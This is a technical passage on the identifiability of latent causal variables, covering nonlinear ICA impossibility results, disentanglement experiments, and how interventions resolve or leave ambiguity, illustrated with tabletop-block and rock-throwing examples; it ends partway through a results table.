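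The statistician Georges Darmois published the simplest construction in 1952. Suppose we observe people's heights and weights, which are correlated. We can keep height and replace weight with each person's weight percentile among people of the same height. The percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 at every height, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together also determine the original weight. But we could equally keep weight and replace height with each person's height percentile among people of the same weight. That gives a second pair of independent components, and the data give us no basis for choosing between the two pairs. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) notes that independence alone would let us call any observed variable an independent component, which is absurd.

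Knowing the distributions of the true sources does not help, because we can stretch each false component separately to give it any distribution. Gresele and colleagues add that the construction produces independent components even if the true sources are dependent. So a network's success in explaining its data with independent latents is no evidence that the world contains independent variables.

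### A false solution for two variables

A second construction starts from the true sources and mixes them without changing their distribution. It has four steps:

1. Replace each source by its percentile, written as a number between 0 and 1.
2. Replace each percentile by the value at that percentile of a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the resulting Gaussian variables by some angle.
4. Convert the rotated values back to percentiles, and the percentiles back to values of the original sources.

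Let F be step 1 applied to every source, Φ the function that turns standard Gaussian values into percentiles, and R the rotation. The whole map, read from right to left, is a = F⁻¹ ∘ Φ ∘ R ∘ Φ⁻¹ ∘ F.

Suppose that s₁ and s₂, the positions of the red and blue blocks along the table, vary independently and are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each position is then its own percentile, so the corresponding Gaussian values are z₁ = Φ⁻¹(s₁) and z₂ = Φ⁻¹(s₂), where Φ is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives w₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and w₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. The false variables are t₁ = Φ(w₁) and t₂ = Φ(w₂).

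| s₁ (red) | s₂ (blue) | z₁ | z₂ | w₁ | w₂ | t₁ | t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.28 | 0 | 0.91 | −0.91 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.81 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

Only the red block moves between the first row and the second, yet both false variables change. Both change again between the second row and the third, where only the blue block moves.

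The data look the same for two reasons. First, the joint density of z₁ and z₂ is proportional to exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Rotation preserves that distance, so w₁ and w₂ are again independent standard Gaussians, and t₁ and t₂ are again independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1. Tests of independence or of the shape of the distributions therefore cannot be used to distinguish t from s.

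Second, the false model's mixing function can undo the map a before generating the image. It computes g(a⁻¹(t)) = g(s), which is exactly the original image. More images would not help, because both models produce the same ones. But a sensor that responds only to the red block would depend on both variables in the false model, just as the alarm depended on both rotated variables in the heat and humidity example.

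Each angle gives another false model. The angle can also vary with distance from the origin, because rotating each circle centered on the origin by a different amount still preserves areas and distances from the origin. One could rotate only the points in a thin ring. A network's variables could then match the blocks' true positions in nearly every image and mix them in the rest. Checking some images against the true positions therefore guarantees nothing about the others, unless a further assumption limits how sharply the mixing function can twist.

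### The disentanglement experiments

In the 2010s many machine learning researchers hoped to learn "disentangled" representations from unlabelled images, with each latent variable corresponding to one factor such as colour or position. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, used the Gaussian rotation to show that this is impossible without further assumptions. Their theorem covers any two or more latent variables that are independent and have a density. Infinitely many invertible maps leave the joint distribution of these variables unchanged but mix them completely, so that changing any one original variable changes every new one. A representation that is perfectly disentangled relative to one model of the data is therefore completely entangled relative to another model that fits equally well.

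*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues, 2019) extends the negative result to any fixed distribution over the latents, whether or not it makes them independent. So replacing the usual Gaussian with a more elaborate fixed distribution does not by itself make the latents identifiable.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders, which are networks that compress an image into a distribution over latent variables and reconstruct the image from a sample. They used six training methods, each with six strengths of the term that encourages disentanglement, on seven data sets of simple images such as toy cars and coloured shapes. They repeated every combination with 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix a network's random starting point. All the networks used the same architecture and optimiser.

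The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. In many cases, a bad setting with a lucky seed scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one.

The researchers also found no reliable way to identify the runs that scored well by luck without using labels. Reconstruction error and other measures that need no labels had no consistent relation to the disentanglement scores. When the researchers chose settings on one data set and reused them on the same data set with the same score but a new seed, the settings did at least as well as a random choice in 80.7% of trials. That share fell to 59.3% when they reused the settings on a randomly chosen data set, and to 54.9% when they also changed the score.

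*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, adds that the scores do not always agree on which representations are disentangled. This disagreement limits what the percentages can show about causal variables, since no score measured whether a representation would support a correct causal verdict.

Later work has mostly looked for assumptions under which the theorem does not apply. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (Moran and Aragam, 2026), a recent overview, names two options, which are to restrict the form of the model or to collect richer data from different environments.

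### Invariance across environments

One natural idea is to look for relationships that stay the same when circumstances change, as causal mechanisms tend to. A glass falls when a block hits it hard enough, whether the table is in a kitchen or a workshop. Other correlations, such as between red blocks and bright light, may hold in only one room. Researchers had already used this invariance to infer causes among observed variables.

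Bing, Hochsprung and colleagues (2024), in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning*, proved impossibility results showing that invariance alone is insufficient to identify latent causal variables. For example, let Y record whether the glass falls, and suppose that the probability of Y given the two blocks' positions is the same in every room. Now replace the positions with their sum and difference. These determine the positions, so the probability of Y given the new variables is also the same in every room. The same holds for any other invertible mixing of the variables that Y depends on. At best, this kind of invariance could separate the variables that Y depends on from the others, without separating the relevant ones from each other.

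### An observed auxiliary variable

Data from environments with different distributions are more informative. Khemakhem and colleagues assume that each image comes with an observed auxiliary variable u, such as a class label, a time index or the room the camera was in. The latent variables must be independent given u, and their distributions must change with u.

Suppose the true latents z₁ and z₂ are independent Gaussians with mean 0. In the kitchen both have variance 1, and in the workshop z₁ has variance 4 while z₂ still has variance 1. After the 45-degree rotation, the covariance between w₁ and w₂ is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁. That is 0 in the kitchen but −1.5 in the workshop, so the rotated variables are dependent in the workshop and violate the assumption. Only rotations by multiples of 90 degrees satisfy it, and these can only reorder the variables and flip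 their signs. If the rooms differed only in the means of z₁ and z₂, the covariance would be 0 in both and every rotation would satisfy the assumption.

Hyvärinen and colleagues sketch the general proof, which replaces rotations with arbitrary smooth mixing. In room u, let the log-density of source sᵢ be bᵢ(sᵢ) + λᵤᵢqᵢ(sᵢ), up to a constant, so that only the coefficient λᵤᵢ depends on the room. The log-density of an image is the sum of these terms plus a term for how the mixing function stretches space. The stretching term is the same in every room. If two models fit the data, we can write this equation for both and subtract the version for one reference room, which removes the stretching term and every bᵢ. A weighted sum of the qᵢ(sᵢ) in one model then equals a weighted sum of the corresponding functions in the other.

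Each additional room gives another such equation. If there are n latent variables and at least n + 1 rooms, and the rooms' distributions differ in sufficiently varied ways, the equations imply that each model's functions are linear combinations of the other's. A model with 20 latent variables would need at least 21 rooms.

The functions qᵢ of the latents are therefore determined only up to a linear map. Khemakhem and colleagues show that this map is often just a reordering, if we exclude cases where, roughly, only the means change. The order of the latents and a separate transformation of each one then remain undetermined. On synthetic data with known latents, their method closely approximated the true joint distribution of latents and observations, while a model without the auxiliary variable did not.

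This is nearly a relabelling, which would preserve actual-cause verdicts, but the separate transformations need not be invertible. Hyvärinen and colleagues note that the simplest models recover only the square of each component. If a latent variable records how far a block has slid to the left (negative) or right (positive) of the centre, its square gives the distance but not the side. A verdict that requires holding "the block is on the left" fixed is then not guaranteed to be preserved.

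Time or an agent's actions can serve as the auxiliary variable, so the prospects for identifying causal variables are better in world models than in models of single images.

### A mixture prior

The auxiliary variable does not always have to be observed. Suppose the latents follow a mixture of Gaussians, such as one cluster for each room, and the mixing function is continuous, invertible and piecewise affine, or made of flat pieces joined together. (Networks built from ReLU units compute piecewise affine functions.) In 2022 Kivva and colleagues proved that such models can be identifiable without cluster labels. Hyvärinen and colleagues list this result among those that constrain the mixing function.

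The basic version identifies the latent variables only up to an invertible affine map. If z follows a mixture of Gaussians, then so does Az + b for any invertible matrix A, and a mixing function that first undoes this map is still piecewise affine. The basic version therefore rules out the curved false solutions but not rotations, which are affine, so humidity can still be mistaken for a cause of the alarm.

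Stronger assumptions about the clusters rule out the rotation. Suppose the latents are independent within each cluster, and each latent has a different ratio between its variances in two of the clusters. Then only reordering and rescaling keep the latents uncorrelated in both clusters, by the same argument as for the kitchen and the workshop. The latents are therefore determined up to order, scale and shift. Changing these only relabels the latents, so every verdict is preserved, but this result again depends on assuming independence.

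### Restricted mixing functions

Another option is to keep the sources independent and exclude most mixing functions. The strictest version allows only linear mixing, which leaves only the order and scale of non-Gaussian sources undetermined. Zhang and Chan (2008), in *Minimal Nonlinear Distortion Principle for Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, proposed choosing the solution whose mixing function is closest to linear. This rule leads to the true sources only if the true mixing function is nearly linear.

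Hyvärinen and Pajunen considered conformal maps, which preserve angles. For two sources and with some further assumptions, they proved that the solution is unique up to a rotation, and they conjectured that the rotation is also determined except in degenerate cases. Buchholz and colleagues (2022) later proved in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* that conformal maps are identifiable. Assuming a conformal map is very restrictive, because smooth conformal maps form a very small family in three or more dimensions. Hyvärinen and colleagues show that if the maps also may not stretch space anywhere, only affine maps remain.

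Gresele and colleagues propose a weaker restriction. A small change in one source moves the observations in some direction, and they require the directions for different sources to be at right angles. They reason that guests at a party do not choose where to stand to suit the microphones or one another, so each voice should influence the recording in its own way. The restriction excludes a large class of false solutions, including many from the two constructions above. Training with a penalty for violating it recovered sources better than training without one. Buchholz and colleagues also found that it blocks certain families of false solutions. Neither result proves that the restriction always identifies the sources.

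For the two blocks, the condition holds as long as moving them changes different pixels, and it fails when one block partly hides the other. The condition also doesn't rule out every mixture by itself. If small movements of either block change the image by the same total amount, then moving the blocks together and moving them in opposite directions also produce image changes at right angles to each other. The 45-degree rotation therefore satisfies the condition, and we need a non-Gaussian distribution of positions to reject it.

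For linear models, Moran and Aragam describe a different restriction, which requires each latent factor to have at least two "anchor" features that depend only on that factor and noise. Gene expression data might contain such features, but few pixels in the tabletop scene would qualify, because either block can pass in front of almost any part of the background.

### Independent latents make the witness useless

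Most of these results assume that the latents are independent, or independent given the auxiliary variable. This is a strange assumption for causal variables, because a cause and its effect are normally dependent. If the gripper pushes the red block, their positions in the same image are correlated, and conditioning on an auxiliary variable such as the room they are in does not remove the correlation.

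A method that assumes independence may still fit such data perfectly. Let the gripper's position be X := U₁ and the block's position be Y := X + U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are independent background conditions. The image is g(X, Y), which equals g(U₁, U₁ + U₂), so a model with U₁ and U₂ as its latents fits equally well if its mixing function includes the equation for Y. This false model recovers the background conditions instead of the causal variables, and it represents the gripper's effect on the block as part of how the image is formed.

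Hyvärinen and colleagues use the same relationship when X and Y are observed. If the effects are linear, the background conditions are independent and non-Gaussian, and the arrows form no loop, independent component analysis recovers the background conditions and then the arrows. This requires knowing which quantities are X and Y. When X and Y are latent too, the equations relating them can be folded into an unrestricted mixing function, so passive observation alone doesn't determine them.

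Losing the arrows between latent variables directly affects actual-cause verdicts. If no latent variable affects another and the outcome is a function of the latents alone, changing the candidate cause leaves the variables in a witness at their actual values. Holding them fixed therefore makes no difference, and the modified Halpern–Pearl definition reduces to the but-for test.

In the bottle example, suppose that Suzy and Billy decide independently whether to throw, and a network learns from pictures of the result. ST and BT are independent. SH and BH are not, because the two rocks never both hit the intact bottle. A model restricted to independent latents could represent the two throws correctly and leave the rocks and the bottle to its decoder. It would contain exactly the right values of ST and BT and reproduce every picture, but it would have no BH to hold at 0. Suzy's throw would be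 only part of a joint cause, as in Halpern's three-variable model. (The theorems above concern continuous variables, but this argument does not depend on that.)

Assuming that the latent variables are independent given the past is less damaging, because each variable can still depend on the previous values of the others. A witness such as "the blue block has not hit the glass" can then be a variable at an intermediate time. But if the push and the fall happen within a single time step, the model has no intermediate time at which to hold anything fixed.

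### What the theorems imply about trained networks

The impossibility theorems show that certain false models exist, but not that training leads to one. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a well-chosen architecture or training method can exploit. For example, a mixing function that undoes a rotated-Gaussian map before drawing two blocks may be harder for a network to learn than one that draws them directly. *Embrace the Gap* (2022) argues that variational autoencoders perform the independent mechanism analysis that Gresele and colleagues proposed. If so, ordinary training already favours mixing functions in which each latent influences the image in its own direction, even though nobody built in that restriction.

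The 12,000 autoencoders are better evidence about practice than the theorems, and they suggest that such preferences were too weak to give consistent results. But those networks were small, had ten latent variables each, and learned from unconnected still images. Current world models learn from image sequences with recorded actions, so the 41% of variation that depended on the seed is not an estimate of seed dependence in these models.

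Even when a network has the right variables, its verdict is not determinate if the only assumptions are independent latents and a smooth, invertible mixing function, because other models that fit the data imply that a different latent variable set off the alarm. The investigator needs some other reason to trust the network's variables, such as labels for the blocks' true positions or a defensible restriction on the mixing function. Moran and Aragam make a related point about tools that interpret a network after training. They argue that if models with different internal mechanisms produce the same data, it is difficult to certify how any one of them behaves.

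The positive theorems also rely on idealised assumptions, namely unlimited data, a training procedure that finds a perfect fit, and a true mixing function in the permitted class. An engineer can count the rooms in a data set but cannot tell from the images alone whether the latents were independent within each room, because the Darmois construction would produce independent components either way.

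## What interventions recover and what ambiguity they leave

Interventions supply evidence that passive images lack. Suppose an engineer records one set of images while the tabletop robot runs normally, another after someone changes how the gripper moves, and a third while someone places the block at random. The camera stays the same, so the mixing function does too, and each new dataset differs from the first in the equation of only one true variable. If the learned variables mix the gripper with the block, that change usually shows up in several of them. A learner can therefore look for variables in which each intervention causes the least change. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) uses the same idea, that an intervention leaves a trace in the data and that this trace is sparsest in the true variables.

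### A gripper and a block

In the earlier example, a gripper at X := U₁ pushes a block to Y := X + U₂. We now assume that U₁ and U₂ are independent standard Gaussians. The gripper intervention raises the variance of X from 1 to 4. The block intervention is perfect and makes Y a standard Gaussian that is independent of the gripper's position.

*Score-based Causal Representation Learning* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2024) measures the trace with the score, the gradient of the log-density, which has one coordinate for each variable. Without interventions, the log-density here is −x²/2 − (y − x)²/2 up to a constant, with one term for each equation.

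- The gripper intervention replaces the first term with −x²/8. Both the old term and the new one contain only x, so only the x-coordinate of the score changes, by 3x/4.
- The block intervention replaces the second term with −y²/2. The old term contained both x and y, so both coordinates change, by x − y and −x.

Varici and colleagues prove in general that a perfect intervention changes the score coordinates of only its target and the target's direct causes. The table shows two tests for the true variables and for two invertible mixtures of them. The first is the number of score coordinates that change, and the second is the covariance of the two variables under the block intervention.

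| Candidate variables | Changed by gripper intervention | Changed by block intervention | Total | Covariance after block intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and y | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| x + y and x − y | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| x and y − x | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

The sum and difference fail because their trace is less sparse. The pair x and y − x has a trace as sparse as the true pair's, but a perfect intervention on y − x would have made it independent of x, and the covariance of −1 shows that it isn't.

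The covariance test works only if the block intervention is perfect. Suppose someone oils the table instead, which raises the variance of U₂ to 4 but leaves the block following the gripper. The second term becomes −(y − x)²/8. Both score coordinates still change in the true variables, but only the second changes with x and y − x. Sparsity now favours the false model, which has no arrow from the gripper to the block. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) requires perfect interventions for this reason. If a soft intervention replaces only a variable's background condition, the data cannot distinguish the causal variables from the background conditions.

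### One or two perfect interventions per variable

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) works out the case in which the latent equations and the mixing function are linear. The method compares the precision matrices (the inverses of the covariance matrices) with and without an intervention. Their difference has rank one if the intervention's target has no causes in the model, and rank two otherwise. Injective linear mixing doesn't change the rank, so a learner can compute it from the observations before knowing any of the variables. In the example above, the gripper intervention gives rank one and the block intervention gives rank two.

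One perfect intervention on each latent variable, together with observational data, determines such a model up to the order of the latents. Their scale is arbitrary, so Squires and colleagues fix it by convention. In the worst case, fewer interventions are not enough. If the engineer intervenes only on the gripper, the data still fit a model with latents x and y − x and no arrow between them. If the engineer intervenes only on the block, rank two reveals the arrow, but preliminary computations by Squires and colleagues suggest that the remaining parameters stay undetermined. *Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) proves that the same number of perfect interventions is sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, when there are more latents than observed variables.

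Several results allow nonlinear mixing. Ahuja and colleagues (2023) studied polynomial mixing functions. *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (Varici, Acartürk and colleagues, 2023) reports that the polynomial assumption already limits the ambiguity to an affine map, and that interventions that fix each latent at a constant then remove the remaining mixing. In the example, if someone holds the block still while the gripper keeps moving, any learned variable that combines the two still varies, so a learned variable that stays constant must depend on the block alone. Buchholz and colleagues (2023) allow any invertible mixing function but require linear Gaussian latents. One intervention on each latent then leaves only order and scale undetermined, according to the survey *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023).

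The theorems of von Kügelgen and colleagues restrict neither the latent equations nor the mixing function to a particular form, beyond smoothness and invertibility. For two latents they need observational data and one perfect intervention on each. Let V₁ and V₂ be the true variables, with an arrow from V₁ to V₂, and let Z₁ and Z₂ be the variables of another model that fits all three datasets. The proof has two main steps:

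1. Divide the density of the data under the intervention on V₁ by the observational density. The term for how the mixing function stretches space cancels, and so does the mechanism of V₂, which has not changed. What remains is a function of V₁ in the true model and of Z₁ in the other. V₁ must therefore be a function of Z₁ alone.
2. Under the perfect intervention on V₂, the distribution of V₂ is the same whatever V₁ is, and the distribution of Z₂ is the same whatever Z₁ is. A smooth invertible map that turns one fixed distribution into another cannot vary with Z₁, so V₂ is a function of Z₂ alone.

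The second step fails for soft interventions, because the two distributions would then depend on V₁ and Z₁. The first step assumes that the other model attributes each intervention to the matching variable. A model that swaps the two targets could also fit, but only if the mechanisms were finely tuned to one another, and the theorem assumes they are not.

For more than two latents, von Kügelgen and colleagues require two different perfect interventions on each. It must be known which datasets share a target, but not what the target is. Comparing two datasets that share a target isolates a single variable. If someone places the block at random with variance 1 in one dataset and variance 4 in another, the scores differ only in the y-coordinate, because the gripper's mechanism is the same in both and the block no longer depends on it. A model with 20 latents needs 40 such datasets. Varici and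 colleagues later showed that the pairing of datasets can also be unknown if observational data are available, and they supplied an algorithm.

Interventions never determine the order of the latents or the separate transformation of each one. von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that no further interventional data could remove this ambiguity, because any intervention in one model has an equally sparse counterpart in the relabelled one. Relabelling doesn't change any actual-causation verdict. But the theorems identify only the variables, the graph and the probabilities, not the equations, so the verdict in a single case may still be undecided.

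In small experiments accompanying the nonparametric theorem, von Kügelgen and colleagues generated 50 systems, each with two latents and two observed variables, and trained one model for each possible graph and assignment of targets. In most cases the correctly specified model gave the highest likelihood on new data, and only this model approximately recovered the latents. Choosing among graphs by likelihood is feasible with two latents, but the number of possible graphs grows very quickly as latents are added.

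### Pairs of images before and after an intervention

The results so far use datasets whose images are not matched with one another. Brehmer, Lippe and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly supervised causal representation learning*, instead use pairs of images showing a system before and after a random intervention, without labels for which variable changed. They prove that such pairs identify the causal variables and the causal structure under mild assumptions, and they recovered both from simple images, including some of a simulated robot arm. *Diffusion Based Causal Representation Learning* (2023), which builds on their result for interventions on one variable at a time, describes the remaining ambiguity as a reordering of the variables and a separate transformation of each, which is again a relabelling.

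Pairs are more informative because the two images share their background conditions, except for what the intervention replaced. If only the block moves between the two images, every learned variable that changes must contain information about the block. A pair is also counterfactual evidence, because it shows the same occasion with one thing changed.

Such evidence is easy to produce in a simulator, as Resani and Shi do, but hard to obtain elsewhere. Jin and Syrgkanis object in *Learning Causal Representations from General Environments* (2023) that collecting it requires direct control over the latent variables. *Causal Triplet* (2023), a benchmark of images taken before and after actions, adds that in real recordings the camera view and the objects hidden from it may change along with the target. A learner that attributes every difference to the action would treat the camera's movement as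 part of the action's effect.

Yao and colleagues (2024) proposed a common account of these methods. As Varici and colleagues summarise it, methods based on interventions or on several views of a scene align the learned representation with known symmetries in the data. For a before-and-after pair, the symmetry is that the unaffected variables keep their values. For separate datasets, it is that the untouched mechanisms keep their distributions. This is compatible with Bing and colleagues' finding that one invariant relationship cannot separate the variables in it. Interventions on different targets leave different sets of mechanisms unchanged, and a mixture of variables has to be consistent with all of these sets at once.

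### Surrounded variables

Perfect interventions are often impractical, so the ambiguity that soft ones leave matters. Varici and colleagues (2023) describe this ambiguity using a property of the causal graph. Variable j surrounds variable i if i is a direct effect of j and every direct effect of i is also a direct effect of j. In the chain Z₁ → Z₂ → Z₃, for example, Z₂ surrounds Z₃ because Z₃ is a direct effect of Z₂ and has no effects of its own. Z₁ does not surround Z₂, because Z₃ is a direct effect of Z₂ but not of Z₁.

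If Zⱼ surrounds Zᵢ, soft interventions cannot rule out a model that replaces Zᵢ with V = Zᵢ + cZⱼ, for some number c:

- The equation for V is the old equation for Zᵢ plus cZⱼ. Zⱼ was already a direct cause of Zᵢ, so V needs no new arrow.
- Each direct effect of Zᵢ must now recover Zᵢ as V − cZⱼ. Zⱼ was already a direct cause of that effect too, so again there is no new arrow.
- A soft intervention on Zᵢ changes only the equation for V. A soft intervention on any other variable changes only that variable's equation.

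The new model has the same graph as the original, unless c happens to cancel an arrow. Each soft intervention on one variable in the original model is also a soft intervention on one variable in the new model. In the chain, we can therefore replace Z₃ with Z₃ + Z₂, but we can't replace Z₂ with Z₂ + Z₁, because Z₃ would then need an arrow from Z₁.

Jin and Syrgkanis proved that this ambiguity is unavoidable. For every causal model that satisfies their conditions, another model fits the same soft interventions but mixes each variable with all the variables that surround it. They also proved that no greater ambiguity remains if each variable has received enough sufficiently different soft interventions, even with nonparametric equations and a general mixing function. More ambiguity can remain with less data or simpler equations. For example, if the latent equations and the mixing are linear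 and each latent variable receives only one soft intervention, a learned variable may combine a latent variable with any of its direct or indirect causes.

A perfect intervention on Zᵢ removes the ambiguity because it makes Zᵢ independent of Zⱼ, while V still depends on Zⱼ. Jin and Syrgkanis note that soft interventions can approximate perfect ones as closely as we like, but even an almost perfect intervention on Zᵢ leaves the ambiguity, because in a model with V, that intervention is an ordinary soft intervention on V. The learner therefore has to know or assume that the intervention removed Zᵢ's dependence on Zⱼ completely.

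Jin and Syrgkanis saw this effect in simulations with linear models. They tested an algorithm on 160 random models with 5, 8 or 10 latents, and it recovered the graph exactly in about 80% of them. The median error was below 1% when they counted mixing with surrounding variables as correct. Without that allowance, the error was typically much larger for surrounded variables and unchanged for the rest.

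The table lists the main results. "Relabelling" includes cases where only order and scale remain undetermined, and "any" mixing function means any smooth, invertible one.

| Result | Latent equations | Mixing function | Data for each latent | Remaining ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squires and colleagues | Linear | Linear | One perfect intervention | Relabelling |
| Ahuja and colleagues | Any | Polynomial | One intervention fixing its value | Relabelling |
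| Buchholz and colleagues | Linear Gaussian | Any | One perfect intervention | Relabelling |
| Varici and colleagues | Any | Linear | One perfect intervention | Relabelling |
| Varici and colleagues | Any | Linear | One soft intervention | Mixing with direct and indirect causes |
| Varici and colleagues | Sufficiently nonlinear | Linear | One soft intervention | Mixing with surrounding variables |
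| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any, two latents | Any | One perfect intervention | Relabelling |
| von Kügelgen and colleagues | Any | Any | Two perfect interventions, known to share a target | Relabelling |
| Varici and colleagues | Any | Any | Two perfect interventions, not known to share a target | Relabelling |
| Jin and Syrgkanis | Any | Any | Several soft interventions | Mixing with surrounding variables |
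| Brehmer and colleagues | General | General | Before-and-after pairs | Relabelling |

### Suzy's hit surrounds Billy's

In the five-variable bottle model, SH (Suzy's rock hits) directly affects BH (Billy's rock hits) and BS (the bottle shatters), and BH directly affects only BS. SH therefore surrounds BH, meaning that it directly affects both BH and everything that BH directly affects. Soft interventions may leave BH mixed with SH. The recoding H′ = SH xor BH mixes these same two variables, and under it Suzy's throw is no longer a cause by itself.

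The theorems concern continuous variables with smooth densities, so the bottle is only a discrete analogue, but we can check the claim for it directly. The recoded equations are H′ := SH or BT and BS := SH or H′, so the arrows are the same as before, with H′ in place of BH. A soft intervention on BH replaces its equation with another function, k(SH, BT). The recoded model then has H′ := SH xor k(SH, BT), which is a soft intervention on H′ alone. If an intervention changes the bottle's equation to BS := m(SH, BH), the recoded equation is BS := m(SH, SH xor H′), which again has the same inputs, with H′ in place of BH. Interventions on ST, BT or SH do not change the equations for H′ or BS.

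Unlimited data from soft interventions on all five variables would determine the graph. The original model and the recoded one would still fit the data equally well, so the data would not determine whether Suzy's throw was an actual cause.

A perfect intervention on BH would settle it. If someone knocks Billy's rock aside in every trial, BH is always 0 and H′ always equals SH. H′ still depends on whether Suzy's rock hits, so the recoded model cannot describe this as a perfect intervention on H′. The experiment that identifies the variable is therefore the same one that the witness for Suzy's throw describes, namely holding BH at 0. (Some perfect interventions on BH would be useless here. If a fair coin decided whether Billy's rock hit, H′ would be independent of SH as well. This is a peculiarity of the discrete example, since adding a multiple of one real-valued variable to another, independent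 one always leaves a dependence.)

Suppose Billy's rock chips if it hits the bottle, and the model has a variable for the chip. BH then has a direct effect that SH does not have, so SH no longer surrounds it. A model with H′ would need an extra arrow from SH to the chip, and its equation for the chip would have to combine SH and H′ in a particular way. The assumptions of Jin and Syrgkanis exclude such special combinations, at least for continuous variables. So whether soft interventions are enough depends on what else Billy's hit would affect.

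Some verdicts hold despite this ambiguity. Suppose a cause is a single variable and has a witness, and nothing surrounds the cause or any variable in the witness. Each of these variables is then identified up to its own invertible transformation. Setting or holding it has the same effect in every model that differs only by the permitted mixing, provided that the models' equations are translations of one another, so the cause remains a cause. Suzy's throw fails the condition on surrounding only because its witness includes BH.

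This problem is likely to be common in cases of preemption, where one process both produces the outcome and stops a backup process from producing it. A simple model of such a case has arrows from the first process to the backup and from each to the outcome. The first process then surrounds the backup, and we need to hold fixed the fact that the backup did not succeed. A more detailed model may avoid the problem by adding a step between the first process and the outcome, but then soft interventions must cover the added step too.

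An investigator with the right interventions may not need to recover the latent variables to predict the effect of combining those interventions. Varici and colleagues show that the scores of the raw observations are enough. If p₀ is the density of the observations without interventions, and p₁ and p₂ are the densities under interventions on two different variables, the density under both interventions is proportional to p₁p₂/p₀, because each of the ratios p₁/p₀ and p₂/p₀ involves only the mechanism that changed. We could then estimate how often bottles would shatter if Suzy did not throw and someone blocked Billy's rock, without a latent variable for either. This requires data in which someone did block Billy's rock, and a system with enough randomness that p₀ is never zero. The estimate is also a frequency over many bottles, so it doesn't give a verdict about any one of them.

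### How realistic the interventions are

Most of the theorems do not require the learner to know which variable each intervention targets, but they do require that each intervention targets exactly one latent variable and that the interventions together cover all the latents. Jin and Syrgkanis doubt that experimenters can arrange this, since the latents are what the experimenters are trying to discover. Even when the target is known, it may be impossible to remove the influence of its causes, and an intervention that leaves this influence in place is called soft. Varici and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, where an intervention sets the angle of one joint but the feasible angles still depend on the other joints.

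Interventions that target a single latent are more feasible in biology, though still imperfect. Squires and colleagues suggest treating cells with different small molecules and keeping only those with selective effects. In a linear model, they can partly test whether an intervention targets one latent, because such an intervention changes the precision matrix by a matrix of rank at most two. A higher rank means that the intervention changed something else as well. Jin and Syrgkanis cite work on single-cell genomics reporting that an intervention can be partly perfect and partly soft, and can sometimes reverse an arrow in the causal graph.

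Some results allow one intervention to change several variables. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* assumes linear mixing and lets each intervention fix several latents at constants. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) uses linear combinations of the score changes from different datasets to recover the latents up to an unknown causal order, then refines the result. Jin and Syrgkanis let every equation change in every environment. For linear models with non-Gaussian noise, they show that having as many sufficiently different environments as latents is enough to identify the graph, and to identify the latents up to mixing with surrounding variables. With soft interventions on one variable at a time, the number required in the worst case grows with the square of the number of latents. Changing many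 equations at once can therefore require fewer environments than changing one at a time, but it leaves latents mixed with surrounding variables, which is the ambiguity that affects Suzy's throw.

The theorems discussed here also assume that no hidden factor affects two latents. Suppose the table tilts by an unknown amount, which shifts both the gripper and the block. In passive data, the gripper's position then carries information about the tilt, and so about the block. If someone sets the gripper's position independently of the tilt, that information disappears. The distribution of the block's position given the gripper's therefore changes, and the data look as if someone had intervened on both, even though nobody touched the block. Li, Pan and Bareinboim (2024) study this harder case. They assume that the latent causal graph is known, including where hidden factors act, and derive which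 latents a given collection of datasets can separate from which others. The separation is often partial, so an investigator would have to check whether it covers the variables in the witness.

### Finite samples and a real experiment

With limited data, estimates of ranks and scores contain errors. Squires and colleagues tested their method on 500 random linear models at each sample size, with five latent and ten observed variables. As the sample size grew from 2,500 to 250,000, the errors shrank and the method identified all the intervention targets in more of the models.

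Jin and Syrgkanis then built a more realistic test from measurements of 90,000 lung cancer cells with different mutations of one gene. They fitted a model to ten of the mutations, generated new data from it, and used that data to try to recover the model. The effects in this model were weaker, so they used sample sizes between one million and 100 million, and they succeeded. Even the smallest sample was more than ten times the number of real cells. They also found their algorithm quite sensitive to the threshold below which it treats a number as zero. With unlimited data, it would not need this threshold.

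In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) tested three kinds of method on a real optical experiment. Light from red, green and blue lamps passes through two rotating polarisers to a camera. The five true variables are the brightness of each colour and the angle of each polariser. The experimenters set all five, so they could choose the causal relations between them and intervene on one at a time. This is close to the ideal case for the theorems, because they knew the target of every intervention and different settings produce different images.

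One of the methods was a contrastive algorithm that Buchholz and colleagues developed alongside their theorem. It received 10,000 images from normal operation and, for each variable, 10,000 from an intervention on it. Gamella and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned variables and the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. They repeated the test on simulated images, each computed without noise from the same five settings.

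| Images | Correlation with true variables | Errors in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated | 0.891 | 2.0 |
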